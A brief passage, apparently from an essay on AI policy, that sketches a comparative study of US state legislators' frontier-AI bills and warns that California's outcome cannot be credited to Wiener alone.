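American states offer the nearest equivalent for AI. A researcher could list every state where a legislator introduced a bill on frontier AI after 2023, record how much work the sponsor put into it, and compare the results in states with similar parties and industries. Sponsors may work hardest where they already expect to win, so the comparison would need some measure of each bill's chances before the work began. California has Wiener, but it also has most of the companies and a large Democratic majority, so it would be a mistake to attribute its results to him alone.
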